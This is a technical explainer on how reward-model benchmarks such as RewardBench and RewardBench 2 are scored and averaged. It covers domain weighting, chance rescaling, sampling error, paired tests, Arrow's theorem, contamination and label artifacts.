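The terms are, in order, factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties. Safety and focus, the two highest-scoring domains, contain just over half of the prompts, so weighting the domains by size would give 88.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are more even, so its score would only rise from 79.5 to 80.4. Malik and colleagues give each domain the same weight, so a prompt in precise instruction following counts about three times as much as one in focus. This helps models that do well on precise instruction following, the harder of the two.

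In every domain but Ties, the score is best-of-4 accuracy. The Ties score combines two conditions. Let $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest rewards among the correct answers and $w_{\max}$ the highest reward among the incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues describe the conditions in words, and the natural way to write them is

$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}$$

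The condition on the left tests accuracy and the one on the right tests the margin. Here is how three imaginary reward models might score four answers to "Name a color of the rainbow":

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Green | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Blue | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap between correct and incorrect | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
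| Spread among correct answers | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Conditions met | Both | Accuracy only | Neither |

If the two conditions had equal weight, the models would get 1, 0.5 and 0 for this question. Malik and colleagues call the result a weighted score but don't state the weights, so readers can't recalculate a published Ties score from the paper alone.

A policy trained with Model B's rewards would gain 0.5 by changing its answer from brown to blue and another 3.0 by changing it from blue to red. Training would therefore mostly push the policy towards always answering "red", although "blue" is just as correct. Malik and colleagues use the margin because they want the incentive to be correct to outweigh any incentive to be less varied. The test also works for models whose rewards are on different scales, because it compares two gaps from the same reward model. For example, multiplying all of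 Model A's rewards by ten would not change its result.

Outside Ties, generative reward models can take RewardBench 2 either by choosing the best of four responses or by rating each response separately, and Malik and colleagues report whichever method works better for each model. This may slightly raise generative models' scores, since a scalar model gets only one attempt. On Ties, the code always uses ratings because some questions have more than 20 answers, according to a copy of the benchmark's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Coarse ratings hurt a model less on Ties than elsewhere. A judge that gives every correct answer 10 and every incorrect answer 3 meets both conditions, but two equal top ratings in another domain would earn it only half a point.

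### Averages across benchmarks

Developers also average the scores from whole benchmarks. Liu and colleagues do this for their Skywork-Reward-V2 models, weighting seven benchmarks equally. The two parts of PPE count as separate benchmarks, so they make up two sevenths of the average. RewardBench and RM-Bench make up another two sevenths and, as Malik and colleagues point out, RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as RewardBench. A reward model that happens to suit those prompts therefore scores higher on both benchmarks.

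Giving benchmarks equal weight does not give them equal influence on the differences between models. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on five benchmarks, and three of the models are enough to see the problem:

| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 68.5 | 69.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 83.7 | 68.9 |
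| Weaker model | 49.8 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Difference | 18.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Near-random model | 22.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 46.0 |

RewardBench 2 has a fifth of the weight but accounts for 54% of the difference in score between the stronger and the weaker model. The two models score almost the same on PPE's human preferences, so that result hardly affects the comparison.

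Part of the reason is that the average mixes two kinds of accuracy. RewardBench 2 mostly measures best-of-4 accuracy, where chance is 25%, so its scores have more room to vary than the pairwise accuracies in the other four columns. The mixture also makes the mean hard to interpret. Chance for these five benchmarks is about $(25 + 4 \times 50)/5 = 45$, so the near-random model's mean of 46.0 is not below chance, although it would be if all five benchmarks were pairwise.

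Even 45 is a little too high, because 25% is the chance level for only five of the six domains in RewardBench 2. Passing a Ties question by luck is much harder. With seven correct and seven incorrect answers, a random ordering has a 1 in 3,432 chance of putting all the correct ones on top. If the chance level on Ties is close to zero, the chance level for RewardBench 2 as a whole is about 21%.

### Rescaling for chance

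One way to make the two kinds of accuracy more comparable is to measure how far a reward model has got from guessing to a perfect score:

$$a' = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the accuracy expected by chance. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The formula follows from a simple model of test-taking. If a reward model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the prompts and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the rescaled score.

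One of Malik and colleagues' models, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has 69.5% on RewardBench 2 and 70.4% on RM-Bench. The two results look equally good. With chance at 25% and 50%, however, they become

$$\frac{0.695 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.59 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.704 - 0.5}{0.5} = 0.41$$

so the model is much further above guessing on RewardBench 2.

Rescaling can't change the order of models on a single benchmark, because it applies the same formula to every score. In an average across benchmarks, it has the same effect as changing the weights, so each point of pairwise accuracy counts 1.5 times as much as a point of best-of-4 accuracy. RewardBench 2's share of the difference between the stronger and weaker models in the table would fall from 54% to 44%. That would still be the largest share, so the different chance levels explain only part of its influence.

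The formula treats every incorrect answer as ignorance, which is too simple for a reward model that is consistently wrong. As a control, Malik and colleagues trained some models on data with the labels reversed. One scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2, which rescales to −0.25. It had learned a good deal about the responses, but it preferred the worse ones.

Rescaling also assumes that 100% is attainable. If disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 75% on a set of pairs, a reward model that scores 65% has covered 60% of the distance from chance to the ceiling, but the formula gives it 0.3. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the ceiling would correct this, but few preference datasets come with a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

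## How much does the ranking depend on the averaging?

Changing the weights in an average can reorder two models only if each scores higher than the other in at least one category. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes how to turn category scores into a single ranking as an important question for benchmarks such as RewardBench 2. The papers don't include alternative averages, but their tables give each model's category scores, so readers can recalculate the rankings with other weights.

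### Two pairs of models that change places

In the 2024 RewardBench results, the scalar model Mistral-RM-for-RAFT is just ahead of stablelm-2-12b-chat, a DPO model. Without Prior Sets the order reverses:

| | Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | stablelm-2-12b-chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 98.3 | 96.6 | +1.7 |
| Chat Hard | 57.9 | 55.5 | +2.4 |
| Safety | 86.3 | 82.6 | +3.7 |
| Reasoning | 74.3 | 89.4 | −15.1 |
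| Prior Sets | 75.1 | 48.4 | +26.7 |
| Score with Prior Sets | 78.7 | 77.4 | +1.3 |
| Score without Prior Sets | 79.2 | 81.0 | −1.8 |

The two models differ most on Prior Sets and Reasoning. At half weight, Mistral-RM's lead on Prior Sets counts as about 13.4 points, slightly less than stablelm's lead of 15.1 on Reasoning. Mistral-RM finishes ahead because it also leads by a total of 7.8 points on Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. The two models would tie if Prior Sets had a weight of about 0.27, so stablelm would finish ahead if Prior Sets had a quarter weight or were left out. The reasons Lambert and colleagues give for reducing the weight don't favour a half over a quarter.

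The gap without Prior Sets may be smaller than 1.8 points, because the swapped Safety weights raise stablelm's score. With the correct weights, its mean over four categories would be 79.9. Mistral-RM would then stay ahead only if the same correction raised its own Safety score by more than 2.8 points.

Dropping Prior Sets from the average leaves the first five models in the table in the same order, but the order changes lower down. Among the 20 models listed, stablelm rises from eighth to sixth, and the generative model prometheus-8x7b-v2.0 falls from 12th to 18th. Prometheus has no Prior Sets score, so its average stays at 75.3 while most of the models around it rise.

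The second reversal comes from RewardBench 2 and depends on whether domains or prompts count equally. In the June 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash led QRM-Gemma-2-27B by 77.2 to 76.7. If every prompt had counted equally, Gemini would have trailed by about 78.9 to 83.0. Malik and colleagues have since updated some of Gemini's scores, and the same thing happens with the new ones:

| Domain | Share of prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Effect on Gemini's lead, equal domains | Effect on Gemini's lead, equal prompts |
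|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 25.5% | 67.4 | 78.5 | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 8.6% | 57.5 | 37.2 | +3.4 | +1.7 |
| Maths | 9.8% | 85.2 | 70.0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 24.1% | 90.9 | 95.8 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Focus | 26.5% | 84.1 | 95.4 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Ties | 5.5% | 80.9 | 83.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Overall | | 77.7 or 79.1 | 76.7 or 83.0 | +1.0 | −3.9 |

Gemini is better than QRM only at maths and precise instruction following. QRM is about 11 points better at factuality and focus. Each pair of domains makes up a third of the average over domains, but maths and precise instruction following contain 18% of the prompts, while factuality and focus contain 52%.

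Of the 21 models in the current table, the top three keep their places when every prompt counts equally, but Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fifth to 14th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from seventh to 20th. The choice of averaging therefore affects whether Gemini appears to be a better judge than the specialised scalar models.

### Sampling error

Even with the weights settled, a score would have come out slightly differently with other prompts of the same kind. Each answer is right or wrong, so if a model's true accuracy in domain $d$ is $a_d$, one prompt contributes a variance of $a_d(1-a_d)$, and the measured accuracy over $n_d$ independent prompts has a variance of $a_d(1-a_d)/n_d$. The variances of independent domains add up, and dividing a sum by $D$ divides its variance by $D^2$. The standard error of the average over datasets is therefore

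$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{D}\sqrt{\sum_{d} \frac{a_d(1-a_d)}{n_d}}$$

For QRM, the standard errors of the six domain scores are 1.9 points for factuality, 3.8 for precise instruction following, 3.4 for maths, 0.9 each for safety and focus, and 3.7 for ties. Together they give

$$\frac{\sqrt{1.9^2 + 3.8^2 + 3.4^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^2 + 3.7^2}}{6} \approx 1.1$$

This calculation treats the Ties score as the proportion of questions passed, which is only roughly right because the score combines two conditions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so QRM's 76.7 could plausibly have been anything from 74.5 to 78.9.

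The top five models in June 2025 scored 77.2, 76.7, 76.5, 76.5 and 76.1. Each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so if the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about $1.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.6$ points. That is more than the 1.1-point gap between first and fifth, so these scores don't establish an order among the five. Today's leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is 2.0 points ahead of the runner-up, the generative judge LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, but by the same calculation that isn't a clear lead either.

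Precise instruction following, maths and ties together have only 445 prompts, but they account for 88% of the variance in QRM's score. Averaging over prompts gives these small domains less weight, which reduces the standard error to about 0.8. Gemini leads QRM by 1.0 point when averaging over domains, which is less than the standard error of 1.6 on that difference. When averaging over prompts, QRM leads by 3.9 points, more than three times the standard error of 1.2. So there is good evidence that QRM is better on this mix of prompts, but not that either model is better when the domains count equally.

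The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but in some benchmarks they aren't. RewardBench's code pairs repeat each problem in six programming languages, and a reward model that misses a bug in the Python version may well miss it in the Java version. If the outcomes for one problem have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + 5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.9$ times the one the formula gives. PPE's correctness part similarly has five pairs per prompt. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error.

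### Paired comparisons

Both reward models evaluate the same responses, so an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, and that part of the error cancels in the difference. The calculation above ignores this because it treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of prompts.

Suppose that two reward models take a test of 500 prompts, and that A gets 400 right and B gets 380:

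| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 90 |

A leads by 4 points. Without the table, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.76 \times 0.24)/500}$, or 2.6 points, and the lead could easily be chance. But the 460 prompts on which both are right or both are wrong contain no information about which is better. Only the other 40 do, and A wins 30 of them. If $p$ is the share of prompts that only A gets right and $q$ the share that only B gets right, the standard error of the difference is

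$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p + q - (p-q)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06 + 0.02 - 0.04^2}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. The lead is now about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. An unpaired test would need more than four times as many prompts to be as precise.

Pairing helps more when the models make similar mistakes. It would probably help a lot in comparing two versions of one model, and less in comparing a scalar model with a generative judge. Miller recommends pairing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), along with publishing the standard error of every score and of every difference between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which reviews later work, reports that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. Pairing requires the result for each prompt, which a leaderboard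 average doesn't contain. Lambert and colleagues have released the individual scores for the models they tested on RewardBench, so anyone can do a paired analysis of those models.

### Variation between training runs

Sampling error comes from the choice of prompts. A second source of error is the training of the reward model, because a random seed determines things like the order of the data. Two runs with otherwise identical settings therefore produce different models.

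In Malik and colleagues' results, two pairs of models share all their listed settings, including base model, data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but score differently on RewardBench 2. The two models built on Tulu 8B SFT score 60.0 and 59.1, and the two built on Llama 8B Instruct score 72.9 and 71.9. The paper doesn't explain what distinguishes the models in each pair, but a different seed is the most likely explanation. These differences of about one point are nearly as large as the gap between first and fifth place in June 2025.

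*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and ran them on RewardBench data. The reward for a typical chosen response had a standard deviation of about 2 across the ten models, on a scale from 1 to 20. Much of that variation doesn't affect the ranking, since a model that scores everything two points higher ranks responses in the same order. The gap between chosen and rejected responses varied less, with an average variance of 2.37 in Chat and 0.09 in Reasoning. Accuracy changes only where this variation turns a positive gap into a negative one.

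Evidence is mixed on how large the effect can get. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studied language models rather than reward models, found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) found much less variation. Its researchers derived a set of written scoring rules from each of five different samples of preference data, and the resulting judges' scores on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. However, only the rules changed between runs, not the language model that applied them.

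Someone who wants to download a reward model can ignore the training seed, because the score was measured on that exact model. The seed matters for claims about methods, such as that one training dataset is better than another. Malik and colleagues list the best result across settings and seeds for each combination of base model and data, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck.

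### Would more benchmarks settle the order?

Averaging over more tasks reduces error if each task adds independent evidence. *Position* (2026), a paper about claims to state-of-the-art results, argues that tasks often share data sources and design choices, so adding more of them doesn't stabilise a ranking. It also argues that different selections of tasks produce different winners.

Developers usually want to know which good reward model is best, and benchmarks are much less consistent about that than about which models are bad. Across 17 of Malik and colleagues' own models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.89 with PPE's human preferences and 0.96 with RM-Bench. But three of the 17 are deliberately poor control models, and every benchmark puts at least two of them well below the rest. Without the three controls, the correlations fall to about 0.46 and 0.78.

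### Mean rank and win rate

Instead of averaging accuracies, one can rank the models in each domain and average the ranks. This gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival the voter places lower, and as the mean win rate, the share of rivals a model beats, averaged over domains. Ranks have no units, so best-of-4 and pairwise accuracies can be combined without rescaling, and a benchmark with widely spread scores can't dominate the result. However, a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20 points.

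Mean ranks also depend on which other models are in the table. Here are the ranks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and QRM on RewardBench 2, first by themselves and then after adding two LMUnit models, the Qwen version mentioned above and one built on Llama:

| Domain | Gemini, of two | QRM, of two | Gemini, of four | QRM, of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Precise instruction following | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
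| Maths | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Focus | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ties | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean rank | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

QRM is ahead of Gemini when only those two models are compared, but Gemini is ahead when the two LMUnit models are added, although neither Gemini's nor QRM's accuracy has changed. Both LMUnit models fall between Gemini and QRM in maths and precise instruction following, so QRM drops two places in each of those domains while Gemini stays first.

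Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show that adding a model to a test of language models often changes the order of the others. They used results from HELM, a suite of such tests, on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, and ranked models by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity. In one subject, adding Llama-2 to 15 more accurate models moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus near the top of the list. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

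Taking a majority vote for each pair of models avoids that problem, because the comparison between two models ignores all others. But it can produce a cycle, as it does in RewardBench 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats Claude Opus 4 in four of the six domains, Claude Opus 4 beats QRM in four, and QRM beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet in four, so no ranking agrees with all three results. The cycle depends on small differences. Sonnet leads Opus by 0.1 points in maths, and Opus leads QRM by 0.5 in the ties domain. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but their criteria included speed, which often conflicts with accuracy. Cycles are probably rarer when every criterion is an accuracy.

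### Arrow's theorem

These difficulties are examples of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In terms of benchmarks, the domains are voters and the models are candidates. With at least three models and two domains, no rule can turn every possible set of domain rankings into a consistent overall ranking while also meeting three conditions:

- If every domain puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
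- The order of A and B depends only on how the domains order A and B, and not on other models.
- No single domain always decides the outcome.

Mean rank violates the second condition. Majority voting meets all three but doesn't always give a consistent ranking.

Gordienko and colleagues look for situations in which majority voting still works. One is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This requires at least one of any three models never to rank last among them. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria on HELM's data, and the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them. It fails on RewardBench 2, where each of the three models in the cycle ranks last among them in at least one domain.

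The ordinary average of accuracies avoids Arrow's result because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as the rankings. Adding the LMUnit models leaves Gemini's average at 77.7 and QRM's at 76.7. But averaging assumes that a point in one domain is worth a fixed number of points in another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting rules for benchmarks with several tasks, criticises averages for treating the metrics of all tasks as homogeneous. This assumption is mild for accuracies on sets of four, but much less so for a mixture of accuracies and margins like the Ties score.

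### Worst domains, item response models and full profiles

A developer who worries about weak spots could rank reward models by their lowest domain score. This makes sense for training, because a policy can learn to exploit whatever its reward model judges badly. But it works poorly when one domain is much harder than the others. All 21 models in the RewardBench 2 table do worst at precise instruction following, so the method would rank them on those 160 prompts alone, with a standard error of nearly 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro would come second and QRM 20th.

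Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of each prompt along with the ability of each reward model. A common version gives the probability that reward model $i$ is right on prompt $j$ as

$$P_{ij} = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma\big(\alpha_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the prompt's difficulty, $c_j$ the chance of guessing correctly, and $\alpha_j$ measures how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. If $c_j = 0$ and $\alpha_j = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the prompt as the opponent. Prompts that every model gets right then have almost no influence on the ranking, and models that took different sets of prompts can still go on one scale. A negative $\alpha_j$ means that stronger models tend to get the prompt wrong, which often points to a faulty label.

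The method needs per-prompt results from many reward models, and it takes its weights from the data rather than from a judgement about which tasks matter. It also assumes that each model has a single underlying ability. Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that the benchmark results of language models are sometimes close to one-dimensional. But a single ability can't explain why Gemini is 20 points better than QRM at precise instruction following and 11 points worse at factuality.

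The remaining option is to publish all the domain scores and rank two models only if one is at least as good as the other in every domain. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) argues for this approach when comparing optimisation algorithms, because of Arrow's theorem. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all six domains, so it would rank higher under any weights. Among the top five models in June 2025, none is at least as good as another in every domain, so all five would be unranked relative to each other. This is of little help to someone who has to pick one of them, who would still need to decide how much each domain matters for the intended use.

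### Testing reward models where they disagree

All these methods start from a fixed set of prompts. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead choose the test items after seeing the reward models' scores. Only items on which two models disagree can separate them, so the researchers spend their labelling budget on the items with the strongest disagreement.

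They took prompts from six existing tests and had a language model rewrite them into harder and more varied versions, partly to avoid prompts the reward models had already seen. For each experiment they drew 1,000 prompts and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored everything, and the researchers rescaled each model's rewards so that its lowest became 0 and its highest 1. For reward models A and B with rescaled rewards $s'_A$ and $s'_B$, the discrepancy on a pair of responses is

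$$\Big|\big[s'_A(x,y_1) - s'_A(x,y_2)\big] - \big[s'_B(x,y_1) - s'_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

If reward model A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.2, and reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the discrepancy is $|0.7 - (-0.3)| = 1.0$. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers kept the ten items with the largest discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better. If only one of the two reward models agreed with Claude, that reward model won the item. A Bradley-Terry model turned all the wins into a ranking. This took 450 judgments instead of the 10,000 needed to label every pair of responses.

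Seven of the ten reward models also appear in the current RewardBench 2 table:

| Reward model | Rank out of ten | Agreement with Claude | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
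| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

Of these seven models, the best on RewardBench 2 comes last in the other ranking, behind even a small DeBERTa reward model from 2023. The two rankings have a rank correlation of about −0.3. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust the Skywork V2 model is.

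The figures only show which reward models Claude tends to agree with in the most extreme disagreements, so an agreement of 24.9% doesn't mean that the model is wrong on three quarters of ordinary prompts. When two reward models prefer different responses, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the average over all ten has to be close to 50%, and it is 49.9%.

The ranking is stable. Five runs with different prompts and language models gave nearly the same order, while choosing the items at random gave much more erratic results. Claude's verdicts on 200 of the items also matched the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

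One reason not to treat this as a better version of the RewardBench 2 ranking is that the criteria differ. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether an answer is correct, while Claude's instructions mention depth, clarity and practicality as well as accuracy. In one published example, both responses correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide, but the Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude the more detailed one. Part of the reshuffling may therefore come from the change of criterion.

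The rescaling could also matter, because a single extreme reward can squeeze all of a model's other rewards into a narrow band. The largest discrepancies would then be on the items where its opponent scores the two responses furthest apart, which are probably the ones where the opponent is most reliable. Luo and colleagues don't report whether this affected the Skywork V2 models. Ranking the rewards before comparing them is one way to check.

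Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model further on 4,500 of these contested pairs and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose by 3.1 points, from 56.8 to 59.9. But their six domain scores after training average 58.0, not 59.9, a gain of 1.2 points. Ties improved by 7.1 points and maths by 4.5, but focus, the largest domain, fell by 5.4. If every prompt counts equally, the extra training lowered the score from 60.8 to 60.2.

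## Can a high average come from flaws in the test data?

No method of averaging scores checks the test pairs or their labels. A reward model's average can rise without any improvement in its judgement if it trained on data similar to the test, if the test contains accidental clues, or if its developers chose it for its score on that test.

### Training on the source of the test

UltraRM-13b had an advantage on the Prior Sets because it trained on the training portions of the same datasets. Lambert and colleagues report the same for the much smaller PairRM. The training portions don't include the test pairs, so this isn't cheating.

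Training on these datasets probably has little effect on the overall RewardBench score. Starling-RM-34B scores 71.4 on Prior Sets without it, and the highest score among the paper's top 20 models is 75.3. Closing that gap would add only 0.4 points to Starling's overall score. The training doesn't seem to help much in other categories either, since UltraRM scores just 58.6 on Chat Hard and 54.3 on Safety.

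One reason for doubting in-distribution scores is that a reward model can learn how a dataset was put together as well as what people prefer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. The researchers define memorisation as

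$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

where $P(y_c \succ y_r)$ is the probability the reward model gives to the human choice. If the 20 models give it 0.9 on average and the other five give it 0.6, the memorisation score is 0.3.

They did this for two datasets and looked for features of the pairs that predicted the scores. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, one of the best predictors was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models. On unseen pairs, the reward models did much worse when a person had preferred a response from a language model that was usually less popular.

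In the other dataset, Community, one language model wrote all the responses, so this clue was missing. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Those users didn't differ from the rest in their English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Neither the recruitment round nor the earlier clue is a good guide to what people in general prefer, but both could help a reward model score well on a test drawn from the same dataset.

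These results are associations and don't prove what caused the models' choices. The reward models had only one billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The authorship clue also has some value, because the reward models tended to favour the language models that people liked.

### Overlap between training and test prompts

A more direct problem is contamination, where the training data contains material from the test. The best-documented case is the 80,000-pair training set that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, used for the first Skywork reward models. The RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of the training set's prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

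The prompts were copied by accident, through Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B only the opening of a conversation and having it generate the user's question. The RewardBench team suspects that Llama was trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them. This is plausible because some of the prompts in RewardBench go back to Alpaca, a widely used training dataset.

Liu and colleagues then ran a script from the RewardBench team that looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words shared by two prompts. They found overlap in other popular datasets as well:

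| Training dataset | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original (v0.1) | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned (v0.2) | 445 | 460 |

The cleaned version leaves out the matching prompts from Magpie Ultra but keeps those from the other sources. This removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Counting matching training prompts can therefore make a dataset look almost clean when a good part of the test is still affected.

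After retraining on the cleaned data, the eight-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches as well gave almost identical results. Liu and colleagues point out that real contamination should have made the original scores higher than the retrained ones. They suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences.

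The increases are too small to support much of an explanation. Each of these averages has a standard error of about half a point, by the sampling error formula given earlier, and the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts were mostly new, Malik and colleagues report slightly lower scores for the cleaned versions than for the originals (75.3 against 75.8 for the larger model and 71.7 against 73.1 for the smaller). So there is no sign that the overlap had inflated the original scores.

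That doesn't make contamination harmless in general. The script compared prompts, and a reward model trained on a test prompt with other responses hasn't been trained on which of the test's responses is preferred. Training on the test's own chosen and rejected responses would be much more serious, because the model could memorise which one was chosen.

### Clues in the labels and responses

A test can contain misleading clues even if no one has trained on it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two in RewardBench. One is in the maths pairs, where the chosen solutions put the final answer in a box, using the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, while the rejected solutions put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that prefers boxes can pick the right solution without checking the maths.

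This could matter a good deal, because maths makes up half of Reasoning and therefore an eighth of the four-category RewardBench score. If a model would get 70% of the maths pairs right by checking the solutions but 100% by looking for the box, looking for the box would add 3.75 points to its overall score. That is more than the difference between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

The other clue is that GPT-4 decided which response was better for some of the Chat Hard prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that this favours reward models trained on preference data labelled by GPT-4, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar. Such a model learns GPT-4's mistakes along with its good judgements, and the test counts the shared mistakes as correct.

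Suppose that GPT-4's labels are right on 90% of pairs. A reward model that is also right on 90% of pairs, but whose mistakes are independent of GPT-4's, would agree with the labels on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of pairs. A second reward model that is right on only 85% of pairs, but repeats all of GPT-4's mistakes, would agree with the labels on the 85% of pairs where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong. Its score would be 95%, which is 13 points higher than the more accurate model's.

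The mechanism is sound, but published results suggest that its effect on Chat Hard is limited. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, yet Llama 3.1 8B trained on it scores only 67.3 on Chat Hard. The same base model scores 87.3 when trained on the original Skywork data, where GPT-4 labelled about a tenth of the pairs. Those GPT-4-labelled pairs come from OffsetBias, whose rejected responses look good but contain specific errors. Much of Chat Hard has a similar design, so the kind of pair in the training data probably matters more than the source of the labels.

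### Saturation

Wang and colleagues also object that the best models exceed 95% on RewardBench, which leaves almost no room to improve. A model that scores 95% in every category gets only about 150 of the 2,985 pairs outside Prior Sets wrong. Real differences between strong models can then appear only in a small number of unusual pairs, and are easily lost in sampling error.

Incorrect labels make saturation worse. If 3% of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score 97%, and a model could score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. Nobody knows the exact limit for RewardBench. The experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model already scores 97.8, so even a small share of wrong labels would matter.

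The developers of the original Skywork models raised the scores of their two models to 95.5 and 96.8 by filtering their data further and adding 20,000 pairs they had previously discarded. They didn't release these versions at the time because they wanted to test them in RLHF first, and said it was unclear whether the scores reflected better rewards or overfitting.

### Fitting to the benchmark

A model can overfit to a benchmark even if its training set contains no test data. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest benchmark score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will be about 0.8 points above their true level on average. If developers also choose training data because it raises the score, the model can get better at the kinds of pairs in the benchmark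 without improving on others.

Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions for the first Skywork models by average RewardBench score. The standard Bradley-Terry loss came first with 93.8, followed by three others with 93.7, 93.6 and 93.4. These differences are smaller than the sampling error. Choosing the standard loss did no harm, but the comparison can't show that it was better than the next three.

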